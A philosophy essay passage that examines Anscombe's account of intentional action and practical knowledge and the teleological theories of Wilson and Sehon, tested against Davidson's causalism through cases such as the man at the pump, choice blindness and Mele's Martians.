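Anscombe wanted to know what distinguishes intentional actions from the other things people do, such as sneezing or wearing out a carpet. She answered that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting. She saw that this might be circular, because it explains intentional action in terms of reasons for acting. So she tried to identify the right sense by considering the replies that reject the question.

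One such reply is "I didn't know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines a gardener who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. If she asks why he is spraying his lawn, he can answer that he is killing the weeds. So the question applies to his action under the description "spraying his lawn" but not under the description "spraying grass killer".

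People also reject the question when they move involuntarily. Anscombe's example is the jerk that the body sometimes gives as one falls asleep. People know that they have jerked without observing it, much as they know where their legs are without looking. But they can't tell what caused the jerk without observation.

The question also does not apply if the answer gives evidence or merely mentions a cause. Suppose Alice says she is going to the office tomorrow, and someone asks why. If she replies that she always ends up there on Tuesdays, she is giving evidence for a prediction about herself. If she replies that she wants to read her e-mail, she is giving a reason to go, and her original remark expressed an intention.

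Someone who answers "For no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?" Anscombe compared this answer to saying "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket. So on her view someone can act intentionally without acting for a reason, as people do when they doodle.

### Motives and mental causes

Some causes are easy to confuse with reasons. A man who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" can know this without observing himself, but being startled wasn't his reason for knocking it off. Anscombe called such a cause a mental cause, and we find it by asking what the person saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to what he did.

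A motive, by contrast, makes sense of an action from the agent's point of view. Anscombe admitted that people say things like "his love of truth caused him to speak", but she thought this meant he spoke "in that he loved the truth". She distinguished three kinds of motive. A forward-looking motive is an aim, such as reading one's e-mail. A backward-looking motive, such as revenge or gratitude, concerns something that has already happened. The third kind, which she called "motive-in-general", puts the action in a certain light, as when we say someone acted out of friendship.

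Anscombe distinguished revenge from a mental cause, although both involve something that happened earlier. On her account, the avenger thinks of the earlier event as bad and of his own action as doing harm in return. The man who knocks over the cup need not think anything about the noise that startled him. She allowed that there are borderline cases, such as "I put it down because he told me to", which could describe either obeying an order or something closer to a reflex.

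This contrast doesn't refute Davidson. In a discussion of Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world*, Daniel Lindquist points out that a "mental cause" in Anscombe's sense is something the person could report as having led up to the action, not just any cause that is mental. Davidson's causes include desires that someone may have for days without thinking about them, so he can agree that Alice's reason is not a mental cause in Anscombe's sense.

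The contrast does help with the case in which the thought of seeing her assistant gets Alice out of bed, though she goes only for the e-mail. Anscombe could call that thought a mental cause and the e-mail a motive, but she would still have to explain what makes the e-mail Alice's motive.

### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He wants to kill the people who live there. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is operating the pump. He is operating it to replenish the water supply, and he is replenishing the supply to poison the inhabitants.

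Anscombe argued that the man performs one action with four descriptions. They are ordered, because each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. The last gives his intention in all of it. Other descriptions, such as "casting a shadow on the grass", may be true of him, but they don't belong in the series, because he isn't pumping in order to cast a shadow.

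In Singh's reading, each end is the man's reason for the action described as a means to it. His reason for replenishing the supply is to poison the inhabitants. Any reason he has for poisoning them must come from outside the series, and may be a backward-looking motive such as revenge.

Anscombe then changed the example so that the man knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He makes the same movements and has the same effect on the household, but "to poison the inhabitants" is no longer among his answers to the question "Why?".

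If we combine the two versions, we get a case like Alice's. Suppose the man hates the family and also needs his wages, and either would be enough to make him pump. Anscombe asked whether someone in his position can settle what his intention is just by stating it. Others can check his answer to some extent. If pumping isn't his job, or if he goes on pumping after his shift because the tank isn't full enough to kill everyone, they have good grounds to doubt that he is only doing his job. But his behaviour may fit either reason equally well.

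Anscombe denied that an inner event decides the matter, such as a silent "now I'll poison them" as the man takes hold of the handle. She argued that when we call an action intentional, we aren't mentioning an extra feature that accompanies it. The order of means and ends is an order in what he is doing, and he need not have gone through it in his head beforehand. But the same movements could belong to a different order, and Anscombe's account of practical knowledge is meant to explain what settles which order they have.

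### Knowledge that makes an action what it is

Anscombe asks us to imagine a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list. When someone means to write one word and writes another, the error is in the writing and not in her idea of what she was doing.

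Most knowledge is more like the detective's record, because it depends on how things already are. Anscombe called this "speculative" knowledge. She described practical knowledge, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* traces this idea to Aquinas's account of how God knows the world. Aquinas held that God knows created things by knowing his own ideas, from which he made them, rather than by receiving impressions from them.

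The word "cause" can mislead here. Aristotle distinguished an efficient cause, which brings something about, as a push makes a door swing, from a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. Most of Anscombe's recent interpreters think she meant mainly that practical knowledge is a formal cause.

Schwenkler gives the example of Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg in order to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone could move in the same way while making an omelette for lunch. Vashti's understanding of her movements makes them part of making a soufflé. Anscombe compared actions with writing. A bag of apples would be a bag of apples even if nobody had ever asked what it weighs, but if there were no such thing as meaning, there would be no words on a blackboard, only chalk marks. Similarly, without an agent's understanding of what she is doing and why, there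 would be only movements and their effects.

Schwenkler thinks this needs a supplement. He uses an example of Wittgenstein's, also discussed by Anscombe, in which leaves say "now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. Even if the leaves also thought of their movements as means to an end, they wouldn't be acting, because the wind would be moving them whatever they thought. So an agent's thought must also guide her movements, and Schwenkler concludes that practical knowledge is an efficient cause as well as a formal one. Kietzmann lists David Velleman, Setiya and Matthew Boyle among others who give it some efficient role, and Kim Frost among those who doubt it has one.

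If Schwenkler is right, Anscombe's account is less opposed to causalism than it first appears. Alice's understanding that she is going to read her e-mail would help to steer her to her desk, much as the causalist needs one of her desires to steer her. A non-causalist could accept this and still deny that the steering makes the e-mail Alice's reason. In Capraru's terms, this would mean accepting basic causalism and rejecting essential causalism.

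### Her criticism of Davidson

Anscombe criticised Davidson directly in two later papers, which Singh discusses. In "Practical Inference" she considered his admission that a belief and desire may cause an action in the wrong way. She replied that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'", because whatever connection we found, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. In her view, Davidson could only assert that there was a right connection, knowing that nobody would find it.

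This is a good objection to the claim that acting for a reason *means* acting from a certain kind of cause, but a weaker one to essential causalism. People could once have asked whether H2O was really water, and the answer would still have been yes. So being able to ask Anscombe's question in every case doesn't show that the answer is ever no. But chemists did find the structure of water, whereas no causalist has produced an agreed account of the right causal connection.

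In "The Causation of Action", Anscombe argues that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Someone might say that an action was intentional because something in the agent's mind "suffused" it. Anscombe thinks this state of mind can't have been a separate experience that caused the action. We can define it only by describing the intentional action, so it belongs to the action.

Anscombe's claim resembles the logical-connection argument but is stronger, since she says that the intention and the action are not two things. Davidson's example of a man who intends to build a squirrel house before he does any building counts against her. Her followers may answer that once he starts, his intention is just the order in his sawing and hammering. But they then have to explain what happened to the state he was in the day before.

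### The answer to the challenge

Kietzmann takes from Anscombe a simple answer to Davidson's challenge, which is that the operative reason is the one that figures in the agent's practical knowledge. As Alice crosses the car park, she knows that she is on her way to the office to read her e-mail. She also knows that she would like to see her assistant and that he will be in. But she doesn't understand herself to be going there to see him, so only the e-mail figures in her practical knowledge.

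We can't always identify the operative reason as the one from which the agent reasoned before she acted, because people often act for reasons without thinking beforehand. Alice may simply have picked up her coat and left. Kietzmann points out that it is also not enough that she *could* have reasoned from the e-mail to the trip, since she could have reasoned from her wish to see the assistant too.

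Davidson asked what makes it true that Alice is going for the e-mail, and Kietzmann answers by appealing to her knowledge that she is. If practical knowledge is the formal cause of an action, this answers Davidson's question, because her understanding is part of what makes the e-mail her reason. Promising works in a similar way. Nobody can make a promise without understanding that she is making one, and her understanding is part of what makes it a promise. If Alice's knowledge were speculative, it would be fair to object that something else already made it true, and that Kietzmann had not said what.

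The comparison also shows a limit of the answer. Just as we can't say what a promiser understands without using the idea of a promise, we can't say what Alice understands without saying that she is going *in order to* read her e-mail. Davidson wanted an account of the "because" in explanations by reasons, and "in order to" is very close to that "because". But a causalist who relies on the phrase "in the right way" is in no better position.

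Anscombe's account deals easily with Davidson's climber. He discovers that his hand has loosened on the rope. If someone asks why he let go, he can truthfully answer that he didn't know he was doing it. His desire to be rid of the other man isn't part of any practical knowledge, so it isn't his reason.

A different version of the case is harder for the Anscombean. Suppose that just as panic opens his hand, the climber thinks "I'm letting go to save myself". His thought puts the movement in an order of means and ends but doesn't influence his hand, and he seems to be in the same position as the talking leaves. Singh notes Sarah Paul's argument that non-causalists face a problem of "deviant formal causation". The natural solution here is to require that the climber's thought guide his hand, but that makes the thought an efficient cause. The Anscombean would then have to say what counts as guidance,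 which causalists have found difficult.

### Acting without knowing that one will succeed

Davidson objected to Anscombe's thesis that people always know what they are doing intentionally. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls this the most influential criticism of the thesis. In Davidson's example, a man writes on a pad with sheets of carbon paper between the pages, pressing hard because he wants to make ten legible copies. He isn't at all sure that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't know that he is.

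Michael Thompson replied that Anscombe was concerned with actions in progress. Someone can truly say "I'm making ten copies" before there are ten copies, just as someone can be crossing the road and never reach the other side. Normally, if the tenth copy were too faint, the man would write the page again, and he would know throughout that he was making ten copies. The example works only if he has just one attempt, and Thompson thought it would take something like a threat from the mafia to limit him to one. In that case, he said, writing the page is like buying a lottery ticket. This isn't the kind of action Anscombe was discussing, even if we say that the man made the copies intentionally.

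Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, offer a case that is harder to dismiss as luck. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, which means he got a hit in a little over a third of his official attempts. The major league average was .263. When he succeeded, it was because of his extraordinary control of his swing, and Shepherd and Carter think it obvious that he got many of those hits intentionally. But if he believes, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, this belief doesn't seem to be knowledge even when it is true, because he fails nearly two thirds of the time.

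The difficulty remains even if we consider the action while it is still in progress. If Pujols has practical knowledge that he is getting a hit whether or not he gets one, it is hard to see why this counts as knowledge. Frost makes a similar point about Anscombe's example of writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with one's eyes shut. If the writing goes wrong in the relevant way, it is false that one is writing those words, so one can't know it.

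In a 2019 book on *Intention*, Schwenkler accepts that Anscombe's claim has exceptions but thinks they are decidedly unusual. Shepherd and Carter disagree. They mention a man who tries to get his rubbish into the bin without scratching his elbow, and a woman who tries to crack eggs without spilling any on the counter. Both often fail, but when they succeed, they do so intentionally.

Shepherd and Carter seem right that intentional action doesn't always require knowledge of what one is doing. But this weakens the Anscombean answer to Davidson's challenge less than it might seem to. Pujols knows that he is swinging *in order to* get a hit, even though he doesn't know that he is getting one. The man with the carbon paper also knows why he is pressing so hard. An Anscombean can say that the operative reason is the one that figures in the agent's understanding of what she is trying to do, whether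 or not she knows that she is succeeding.

### The man who thinks he is helping a friend

It is more damaging if people can be wrong about what they are trying to achieve. Kietzmann describes Adrian, who gives money to his friend Betty when she is in financial trouble. Adrian deceives himself into thinking he is doing it to help her, when he really wants to appear generous to himself and to others. The reason that figures in Adrian's understanding of his action is Betty's trouble, but his real reason seems to be his vanity.

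Davidson can explain this by his view that a self-deceiver's mind is divided. He thought that a belief and desire in one part could make sense of an action while a belief and desire in another part caused it. On this view, Adrian's wish to help makes sense of his gift, but his wish to appear generous causes it.

An Anscombean might reply that people can know only what is true. If Adrian isn't giving the money to help Betty, he can't know that he is, so the account doesn't imply that helping her is his reason. But his vanity isn't part of his practical knowledge either, so he would have no operative reason. An Anscombean who replies this way also gives up the idea that an agent's understanding makes a reason operative, since something else must make Adrian's understanding false.

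Singh thinks Anscombe would have denied that Adrian is mistaken. Anscombe denied that someone who says "I don't know why I did it" has a reason "if only he knew it", even if a psychoanalyst later persuades him to accept something as his reason. On this view, vanity may be a cause of Adrian's gift, but his reason is to help Betty. This view is consistent but hard to believe, because we criticise people like Adrian for their motives, and their sincerity doesn't usually change our minds.

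We may do better to distinguish what Adrian knows from what he will admit. Suppose he waits until other people are in the room to hand over the cheque, and mentions the gift to them afterwards. He does these things intentionally and skilfully, and they serve the purpose of appearing generous. So perhaps he has a practical grasp of this purpose but describes it falsely, even to himself. This would save Anscombe's account, but it would mean an agent's sincere answer to the question "Why?" doesn't always express her practical knowledge. We would have to use the rest of her behaviour to decide when it does. Kietzmann supplements Anscombe with von Wright's idea that an explanation should also fit what we know of the agent's life and character.

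### Experiments on the reasons people give

Psychologists have found that people often give false explanations of what they do. Nisbett and Wilson's classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argues that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position.

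Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. An experimenter showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used a conjuring trick to give them the other photograph. Participants detected only about a quarter of the switches, even counting those they reported afterwards. On the other switched trials, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other one.

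Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. His group called this failure to notice "choice blindness". According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments found that many people still miss such changes when researchers take account of attention, engagement with the task and social pressure. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) compared the language people used to explain real and switched choices, and found very few differences.

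Patients with a "split brain" provide a more extreme example. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain received a picture of a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The left half, which also controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. When they asked him about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

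These findings show that someone can sincerely and confidently give a wrong explanation of her behaviour, and that it can seem to her that she just knows the explanation when she is making it up. So Alice's confidence that she came for the e-mail doesn't prove that she has practical knowledge of it.

But practical knowledge, as Anscombe describes it, is mainly knowledge of purposes, and much of this evidence concerns influences on choice that are not purposes. Position influenced people's choices in the study of stockings, but it was not a candidate reason for them, since nobody chose the right-hand pair *in order to* have the one on the right. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt softer may be wrong about the stockings and still be telling the truth about her reason, since people can act on false beliefs. She may even be right to deny that she cared about position. If she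 examined the pairs from left to right and moved on whenever the next seemed at least as good, she would tend to end up on the right. Singh also notes that Sandis has criticised how philosophers interpret Nisbett and Wilson's results.

The choice-blindness experiments are more relevant, because the features someone finds attractive in a face can be her reasons for choosing it. But on the switched trials, participants were explaining a choice they had never made, so there was no operative reason behind it for them to report. They were also speaking afterwards, whereas Anscombe's claim is about what people know while they are acting. Participants presumably knew, as they pointed, that they were pointing to the face they found more attractive.

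The split-brain patient is the hardest case for Anscombe. He pointed to the shovel on purpose, as far as anyone could tell, and he was wrong about why. An Anscombean can say that he should have answered "I don't know why I did it", and that the half of his brain that spoke was not the half that had directed his hand. But on this reply, whether his answer expressed practical knowledge depends on what directed his hand. Most people have no such division, but Alice could easily be wrong about why she chose to go in on a Tuesday without being wrong that she is going in to read her e-mail.

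## Wilson and Sehon on purpose

When Alice says that she is going to the office in order to read her e-mail, she explains her action by giving its goal. Philosophers call such explanations teleological. Causalists usually accept them but think they are causal explanations in different words. On their view, Alice is going in order to read her e-mail if her desire to read it is causing her, in the right way, to go. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold instead that the operative reason is the goal at which an agent directs her behaviour, and that directing behaviour at a goal is not just a matter of its having certain causes.

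### An intention about this trip

Wilson set out his view in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989). Speaks (2004) explains in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* that Wilson wanted to reopen a dispute many philosophers thought Davidson had settled. People sometimes use "cause" to mean little more than a rational ground, and Wilson saw no need to deny that reasons are causes in that sense. He took the dispute to be about the kind of causation that physical scientists study.

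Suppose Alice wants to read her e-mail. On Wilson's account, reading it is a potential objective for her because she sees it as possible and in some way desirable. Her belief that going to the office will let her read it gives her a potential plan. If she goes because she has this desire and belief, reading her e-mail becomes the actual objective of her trip. Her wish to see her assistant gives her another potential objective, but it does not become an actual objective of the trip.

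This sketch contains the word "because", which Davidson wanted someone to explain. Wilson explains it in terms of purpose. Alice makes her trip *for the purpose of* satisfying her desire to read her e-mail, not her desire to see her assistant. Speaks expects that Davidson would have treated this as only an early stage of his own theory and gone on to explain purpose in terms of causation.

But Wilson has more to offer. With some qualifications, he treats these claims as equivalent:

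- Alice goes to the office in order to read her e-mail.
- She goes for the purpose of reading her e-mail.
- In going, she intends to read her e-mail.
- She goes with the intention of reading her e-mail.

Speaks, who is not sure he has Wilson right, thinks Wilson's view leads to the further claim that Alice intends *of this trip* that it will let her read her e-mail. Wilson needs this claim to distinguish the reason for which someone acts from other reasons she has for the same action, a distinction Davidson explained by causation.

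Someone who wants a taxi will usually be happy with any taxi, but someone who waves at a taxi coming round the corner wants that one to stop. Alice's desire to read her e-mail and her belief that she can do so at the office are like wanting a taxi, because neither is about a particular trip. She could have both on a day when she goes to the office for some other reason, which is why Davidson adds a causal link. An intention that this particular trip let her read her e-mail already connects the trip with the e-mail. Philosophers call such attitudes *de re*, which means "about the thing".

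An attitude about this trip is still not enough to determine which reason Alice acts for. As she crosses the car park, she may also be pleased that this very trip will take her past her assistant's desk, even if that isn't why she is going. The attitude has to be an intention, which for Wilson involves her consciously directing her movements at an objective. Speaks points out that we then can't define this intention in terms of other attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.

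Wilson answers Davidson's challenge by saying that Alice directs her trip at reading her e-mail and not at seeing her assistant. This distinguishes the two reasons, but it relies on a notion of directing that Wilson doesn't analyse. A causalist will say that directing a movement is just having an intention that steers it.

Barry objects that someone can have the right intention about what she is doing and still not act intentionally. In one of his cases, a hypnotist called Evan makes Marti want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets is the way to do it. As she puts her money on the counter, she intends of that movement that it will impress Evan. Barry thinks she clearly isn't acting intentionally.

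It seems more natural to say that Marti buys the tickets on purpose, and that the problem is how she acquired that purpose. A review of Sehon's 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a similar case from Alfred Mele. Neurologists secretly implant a hard-working colleague's values in Beth, who then spends fourteen hours on philosophy. The reviewer agrees with Mele that Beth isn't responsible for this, but she surely does the work in order to do philosophy.

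Barry also imagines Andy, a terrible basketball player, who throws the ball wildly. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which turns on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Andy doesn't score intentionally, but he does *throw* in order to score, and Wilson needs only that to say what Andy's reason for throwing was.

Wilson can accept that Alice's desire causes her trip, as long as causing the trip isn't what makes the desire her reason. Capraru replies that Wilson must then explain what would otherwise be a coincidence, that two separate relations, purpose and causation, always hold between the same reasons and actions. Wilson might answer that nobody can direct her behaviour at a goal unless her wanting the goal moves her. But if being moved in this way is part of directing behaviour, then causation is part of the relation that selects her reason.

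### Finding the goal

Sehon, a philosopher at Bowdoin College, goes further than Wilson and denies that reasons cause actions at all. In 2000 he suggested that philosophers widely accept the causal theory because they think nobody has developed an alternative. He tried to develop one in his book *Teleological Realism* (2005).

Sehon starts from the principles that agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals and that the goals they have are of value. Both apply "given the agent's circumstances, epistemic situation, and intentional states" (quoted in Löhrer 2016, *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*). So if Alice doesn't know that the mail server is down, going to the office is still an appropriate way for her to try to read her e-mail.

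Sehon derives two instructions for anyone who wants to know what an agent is aiming at.

- Find a goal for which her behaviour is the best means.
- Find the most valuable goal at which she could be directing that behaviour.

Following these instructions requires a wider theory of what the agent believes and wants. Löhrer gives the example of Sally, who presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that she has to submit at once. Pressing that key may be an excellent way to delete a file, but people who know Sally know that the paper mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive. If they supposed that she meant to delete it, they would have to revise most of what they think about her. It is simpler to suppose that she mistakenly thought the key would save the file.

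The principles also help Sehon decide what counts as an agent. Stoutland reports some of Sehon's verdicts in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. We may say that a heat-seeking missile turns in order to follow its target, but we can replace this with a causal explanation and lose nothing. Sehon thinks the same is true of a wasp, because a wasp is very unlikely to have a system of values. A cat's behaviour is richer, and we can understand how being fed or let outside might be of value from the cat's point of view. In his 2016 book, Sehon accepts that agency comes in degrees, and that behaviour is less fully an action the less sense it makes given the agent's plans and goals.

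The instructions do little to show which goal Alice was pursuing on the morning of her trip. Going to the office is a good means to both of her goals. If one goal is more valuable to her, the second instruction favours it, but this could give the wrong result. She might care far more about seeing her assistant, who is about to move abroad, and still go in only to read her e-mail because she is thinking about a message she is expecting. So it matters that Sehon also considers what she would have done in different circumstances.

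### The server and the assistant

According to Sehon, explaining an action by its goal supports claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If Alice is going to the office in order to read her e-mail, then, other things being equal, she would have gone somewhere else if she had needed to go there to read it. If she had not had that goal, she would not have gone to the office.

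Suppose first that Alice hears at breakfast that the mail server is down. If she is aiming only at reading her e-mail, she stays at home, although her assistant will be in. Now suppose instead that the server is working and she hears that her assistant is away. She goes to the office as usual. If her goal had been to see him, she would have done the opposite in each case. (This assumes that her wish to see him would not have got her to the office by itself; if it would have, it is a backup reason, and she might go in even with the server down.)

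In another test, as Stoutland describes it, Sehon asks whether someone would still have acted as she did if the action had served one goal but damaged the other. If Alice would go to the office for her e-mail even if going meant missing her assistant, that is good evidence that her goal is to get her e-mail.

Barry offers a case in which it is harder to rely on what would have happened. Robyn's cat sits on her keyboard, and she is so afraid of it that she has less than a 5% chance of bringing herself to move it. To her surprise, she waves her hand just as she intended and the cat leaps off. In most similar situations she would have done nothing, yet she clearly acted intentionally and in order to move the cat. Sehon's claims hold only "other things being equal", so he can reply that fear would have stopped Robyn in the other situations. But her purpose does seem to be a fact about what she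 actually did.

Sehon would agree, because he doesn't think facts about other circumstances make an explanation true. The *Notre Dame* reviewer gives the example of Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. We may be able to tell which from what Joe would have done in other circumstances. But the reviewer asks what it is about Joe that explains why he would have done those things. Sehon replies that Joe was directing his behaviour at one of these goals. He considers this a basic fact that doesn't need a non-teleological explanation.

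Löhrer thinks that Sehon's method for identifying goals meets Davidson's challenge. It does meet the part that Queloz called epistemic, but Löhrer himself says that causalists have to use the same method, because they can't watch a chain of events from Alice's brain states to her legs.

Löhrer and Sehon discussed the metaphysical part in *The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist* (2016). A causalist says that a causal fact makes the e-mail Alice's reason, and Sehon says that a teleological fact does. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate. Unless it has independent evidence, neither side can use its own fact against the other without assuming what it needs to prove.

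A stalemate would be enough to defeat Davidson's argument, because he needed his explanation to be better than its rivals, whereas Sehon only needs his own to be as good. But a causalist might break the tie by appealing to simplicity, since everyone needs causation to explain events like a window breaking, and Sehon adds a second kind of explanation that applies almost only to actions. Löhrer answers that actions and other events need different kinds of explanation, and that nobody has said in purely causal terms what "in the right way" means. Sehon's case therefore depends heavily on whether he can show that purpose doesn't reduce to causation.

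### The case against reduction

Sehon partly relies on the failure of other people's attempts to deal with deviant causal chains, but he also has arguments of his own. One concerns the variety of causes behind goal-directed behaviour. Whenever a person or animal pursues a goal, something causes its body to move. Sehon expects these causes to differ when Alice walks across a car park, a cat scratches at a door, and a chess player slides a bishop along a diagonal. He doubts that physical scientists will find any natural property that all such causes share. If there is no such property, we can't define pursuing a goal by describing the causes of behaviour.

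Capraru accepts that physicists are unlikely to find a definition of rational behaviour, but replies that cognitive scientists might, because not all causal generalizations belong to physics. Natural selection, for comparison, has produced claws, gills and seed pods by very different physical routes, and no physicist could say what those routes have in common. Biologists describe what the cases share at a higher level, in terms of how organisms interact with their environments, and don't conclude that adaptation is a basic feature of the world. Nobody has yet given such a description of acting for a goal, but the argument shows at most that a definition in the language of physics is unlikely.

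Another of Sehon's arguments, as Stoutland summarizes it, starts from the idea that every movement of Alice's body has a complete physical history.

1. Physiologists could in principle trace her movements back through her nerves and brain without finding any gaps.
2. So her desire causes her movements only if it is identical with one of the physical causes.
3. But desires are not identical with states of the brain.
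4. So her desire doesn't cause her movements.

Davidson would have rejected the third step, since he thought that every mental event that causes a physical event is itself physical. Stoutland accepts the third step and rejects the second.

Sehon also argues that "she went in order to read her e-mail" and "her desire to read her e-mail caused her to go" support different claims. The first implies that she wouldn't have gone if reading it had not been her goal, and the second that she wouldn't have gone if she had not *wanted* to read it. Stoutland answers that this is a difference between goals and desires, not between teleology and causation. He is right that goals and desires differ, since Alice wants to see her assistant but hasn't made it her goal. But a causalist could say that having a goal causes her to go.

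Even if these arguments succeeded, Sehon's conclusion would leave something unexplained. He admits that human behaviour reliably fits his two principles and that, on his view, this is "a brute, irreducible fact with no further explanation". He also admits that, other things being equal, a theory that explained it would be better.

Wilson similarly takes it as a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective will not even try to act. Capraru objects that people's rationality often has an ordinary explanation. He imagines that lack of sleep leads him to eat a whole meringue pie he meant to share with his guests. The next day, after sleeping, he eats sensibly. If sleep explains why his behaviour now fits his reasons, the fit isn't fundamental.

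Barry argues that the problem for Sehon is even more serious. An agent controls what she does partly by adjusting it when things go wrong. If Alice's having a goal has no effect on anything, it is hard to see how it helps her find another way in when the main door is locked. Sehon can say that events in her brain produce the adjustment and that citing her goal answers a different question about it. But then the events in her brain must always fit her goal, and he has said that nothing explains why they do. A non-causalist who, like Wilson, can accept that reasons are causes doesn't have this problem.

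### Norm and the Martians

Mele raises a well-known objection to both Wilson and Sehon with a thought experiment. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind to learn what he intends, then paralyse his body and send electrical jolts to his muscles so that he climbs the ladder just as he was going to. If they find any sign that he is about to change his mind, they return control of his body to him.

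Norm's behaviour seems to pass all of Sehon's tests. Climbing the ladder is a good way to get the hat, and Norm values the hat. If he had believed that it was in the garage, he would have intended to go there, and presumably the Martians would have taken him. Yet the Martians are controlling his body, and Norm doesn't seem to be doing anything at all. If so, a person can have a goal, and his body can move in a way that fits it, without his acting for that goal.

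Sehon replies that Norm is acting. He imagines that Norm intends to shoot someone and the Martians make his finger squeeze the trigger. We would hold Norm fully responsible, and Sehon takes this as evidence that squeezing the trigger was Norm's action. The *Notre Dame* reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for it only if we already believed it was his action. We might also blame Norm for what he intended and was about to do, even if he didn't do it.

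Sehon's other reply is better. He describes Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a tiny device in the finger and another in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger. A computer then makes it move just as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The reviewer disagrees, and compares Jane with Jaya, whose nerves can't carry any of her intentions to her muscles and whose body depends entirely on such a machine. The reviewer thinks that when Jaya intends to raise her hand and the computer makes it go up, she hasn't raised it.

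Sehon seems to be right about Jane, since the computer has no plans for her finger and only replaces a damaged nerve. But Norm's case then looks different, because the Martians decide what to do with what they read. Peacocke's example of the neurophysiologist raised the same difficulty for causal theories, and Bishop dealt with it by restricting the causal route from intention to movement. So anyone who thinks that Jane acts and Norm doesn't has to think that the causal route matters. But Sehon has to treat Norm like Jane, because he holds that the causal history of behaviour has no bearing on whether it is a free action, and he counts all goal-directed actions as free.

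The reviewer then changes the example so that the Martians move Norm up the ladder before he has any desire or intention to climb it, though he would soon have formed one. Sehon agrees that this time Norm isn't acting. Norm would be amazed to find his body climbing, and his amazement would make no sense if he were climbing on purpose. The reviewer replies that people often surprise themselves. The reviewer once arrived at the stove deep in thought and was amazed to be there, although the smell of fresh cookies explained the walk.

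In a final version, Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians move him up the ladder before he has decided which to do. The reviewer thinks that Norm now has the relevant goal, so Sehon must say that Norm is acting. But a desire is not yet a goal, as Alice's wish to see her assistant shows. Norm hasn't decided to climb the ladder, and he would be as surprised as before, so Sehon can give the same answer to both versions.

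So only Mele's original case causes serious trouble, and it supports causalism less than it may seem to. The Martians move Norm's body as they do because of what they find in his mind, so his intention helps cause the climb, although Barry says that Norm's goals are not causally related to what his body does. A simple causal theory would therefore also count him as acting. The case gives us reason to think that acting requires a suitable causal route, but it doesn't show that Alice's e-mail is her reason in virtue of causing her trip. Wilson could accept a causal condition on acting and still use purpose to distinguish one reason from another.

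### Causes without laws

Stoutland agrees with Sehon that we can't reduce everyday explanations of action to physical science, but he thinks many of them are still causal. In his view, Sehon overlooks this possibility by assuming that all causal explanation works by laws and belongs to physical science.

Stoutland takes a more general idea of causation from Anscombe, who held that effects derive from their causes and that this need not involve a law. Suppose Klaus gives money to a beggar because, as he sees it, she is poor, though she may be rich and putting on an act. This explains what his giving derived from. It was enough to make him give on this occasion, but it doesn't follow that he will give to the next beggar he meets, even in the same circumstances. A neuroscientist could explain the same arm movements, describing them as movements of muscle. Stoutland sees no conflict between the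 two explanations, because they describe the event differently.

Stoutland also argues that Sehon's answer to Davidson is itself causal. Sehon says that Alice would not have gone to the office if she had not had the goal of reading her e-mail, and Stoutland regards this as a claim about what produced her trip. Sehon denies that he is describing "some sort of mysterious noncausal means of bringing about behavior". On his view, brain states bring about the behavior, and the goal is what the behavior was directed toward.

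Stoutland moves a little quickly here, since one thing can depend on another without being its effect. If Alice's sister had not had a baby, Alice would not have become an aunt, but the birth made her an aunt without acting on her. Her trip depends on her goal in a different way. Without the goal, she would have stayed in bed and not walked across the car park. When an event would not have happened without an earlier state of a person, it is natural to say that the state helped to produce it. Stoutland is therefore more convincing on this point, though he defends a much weaker claim than Davidson's theory.

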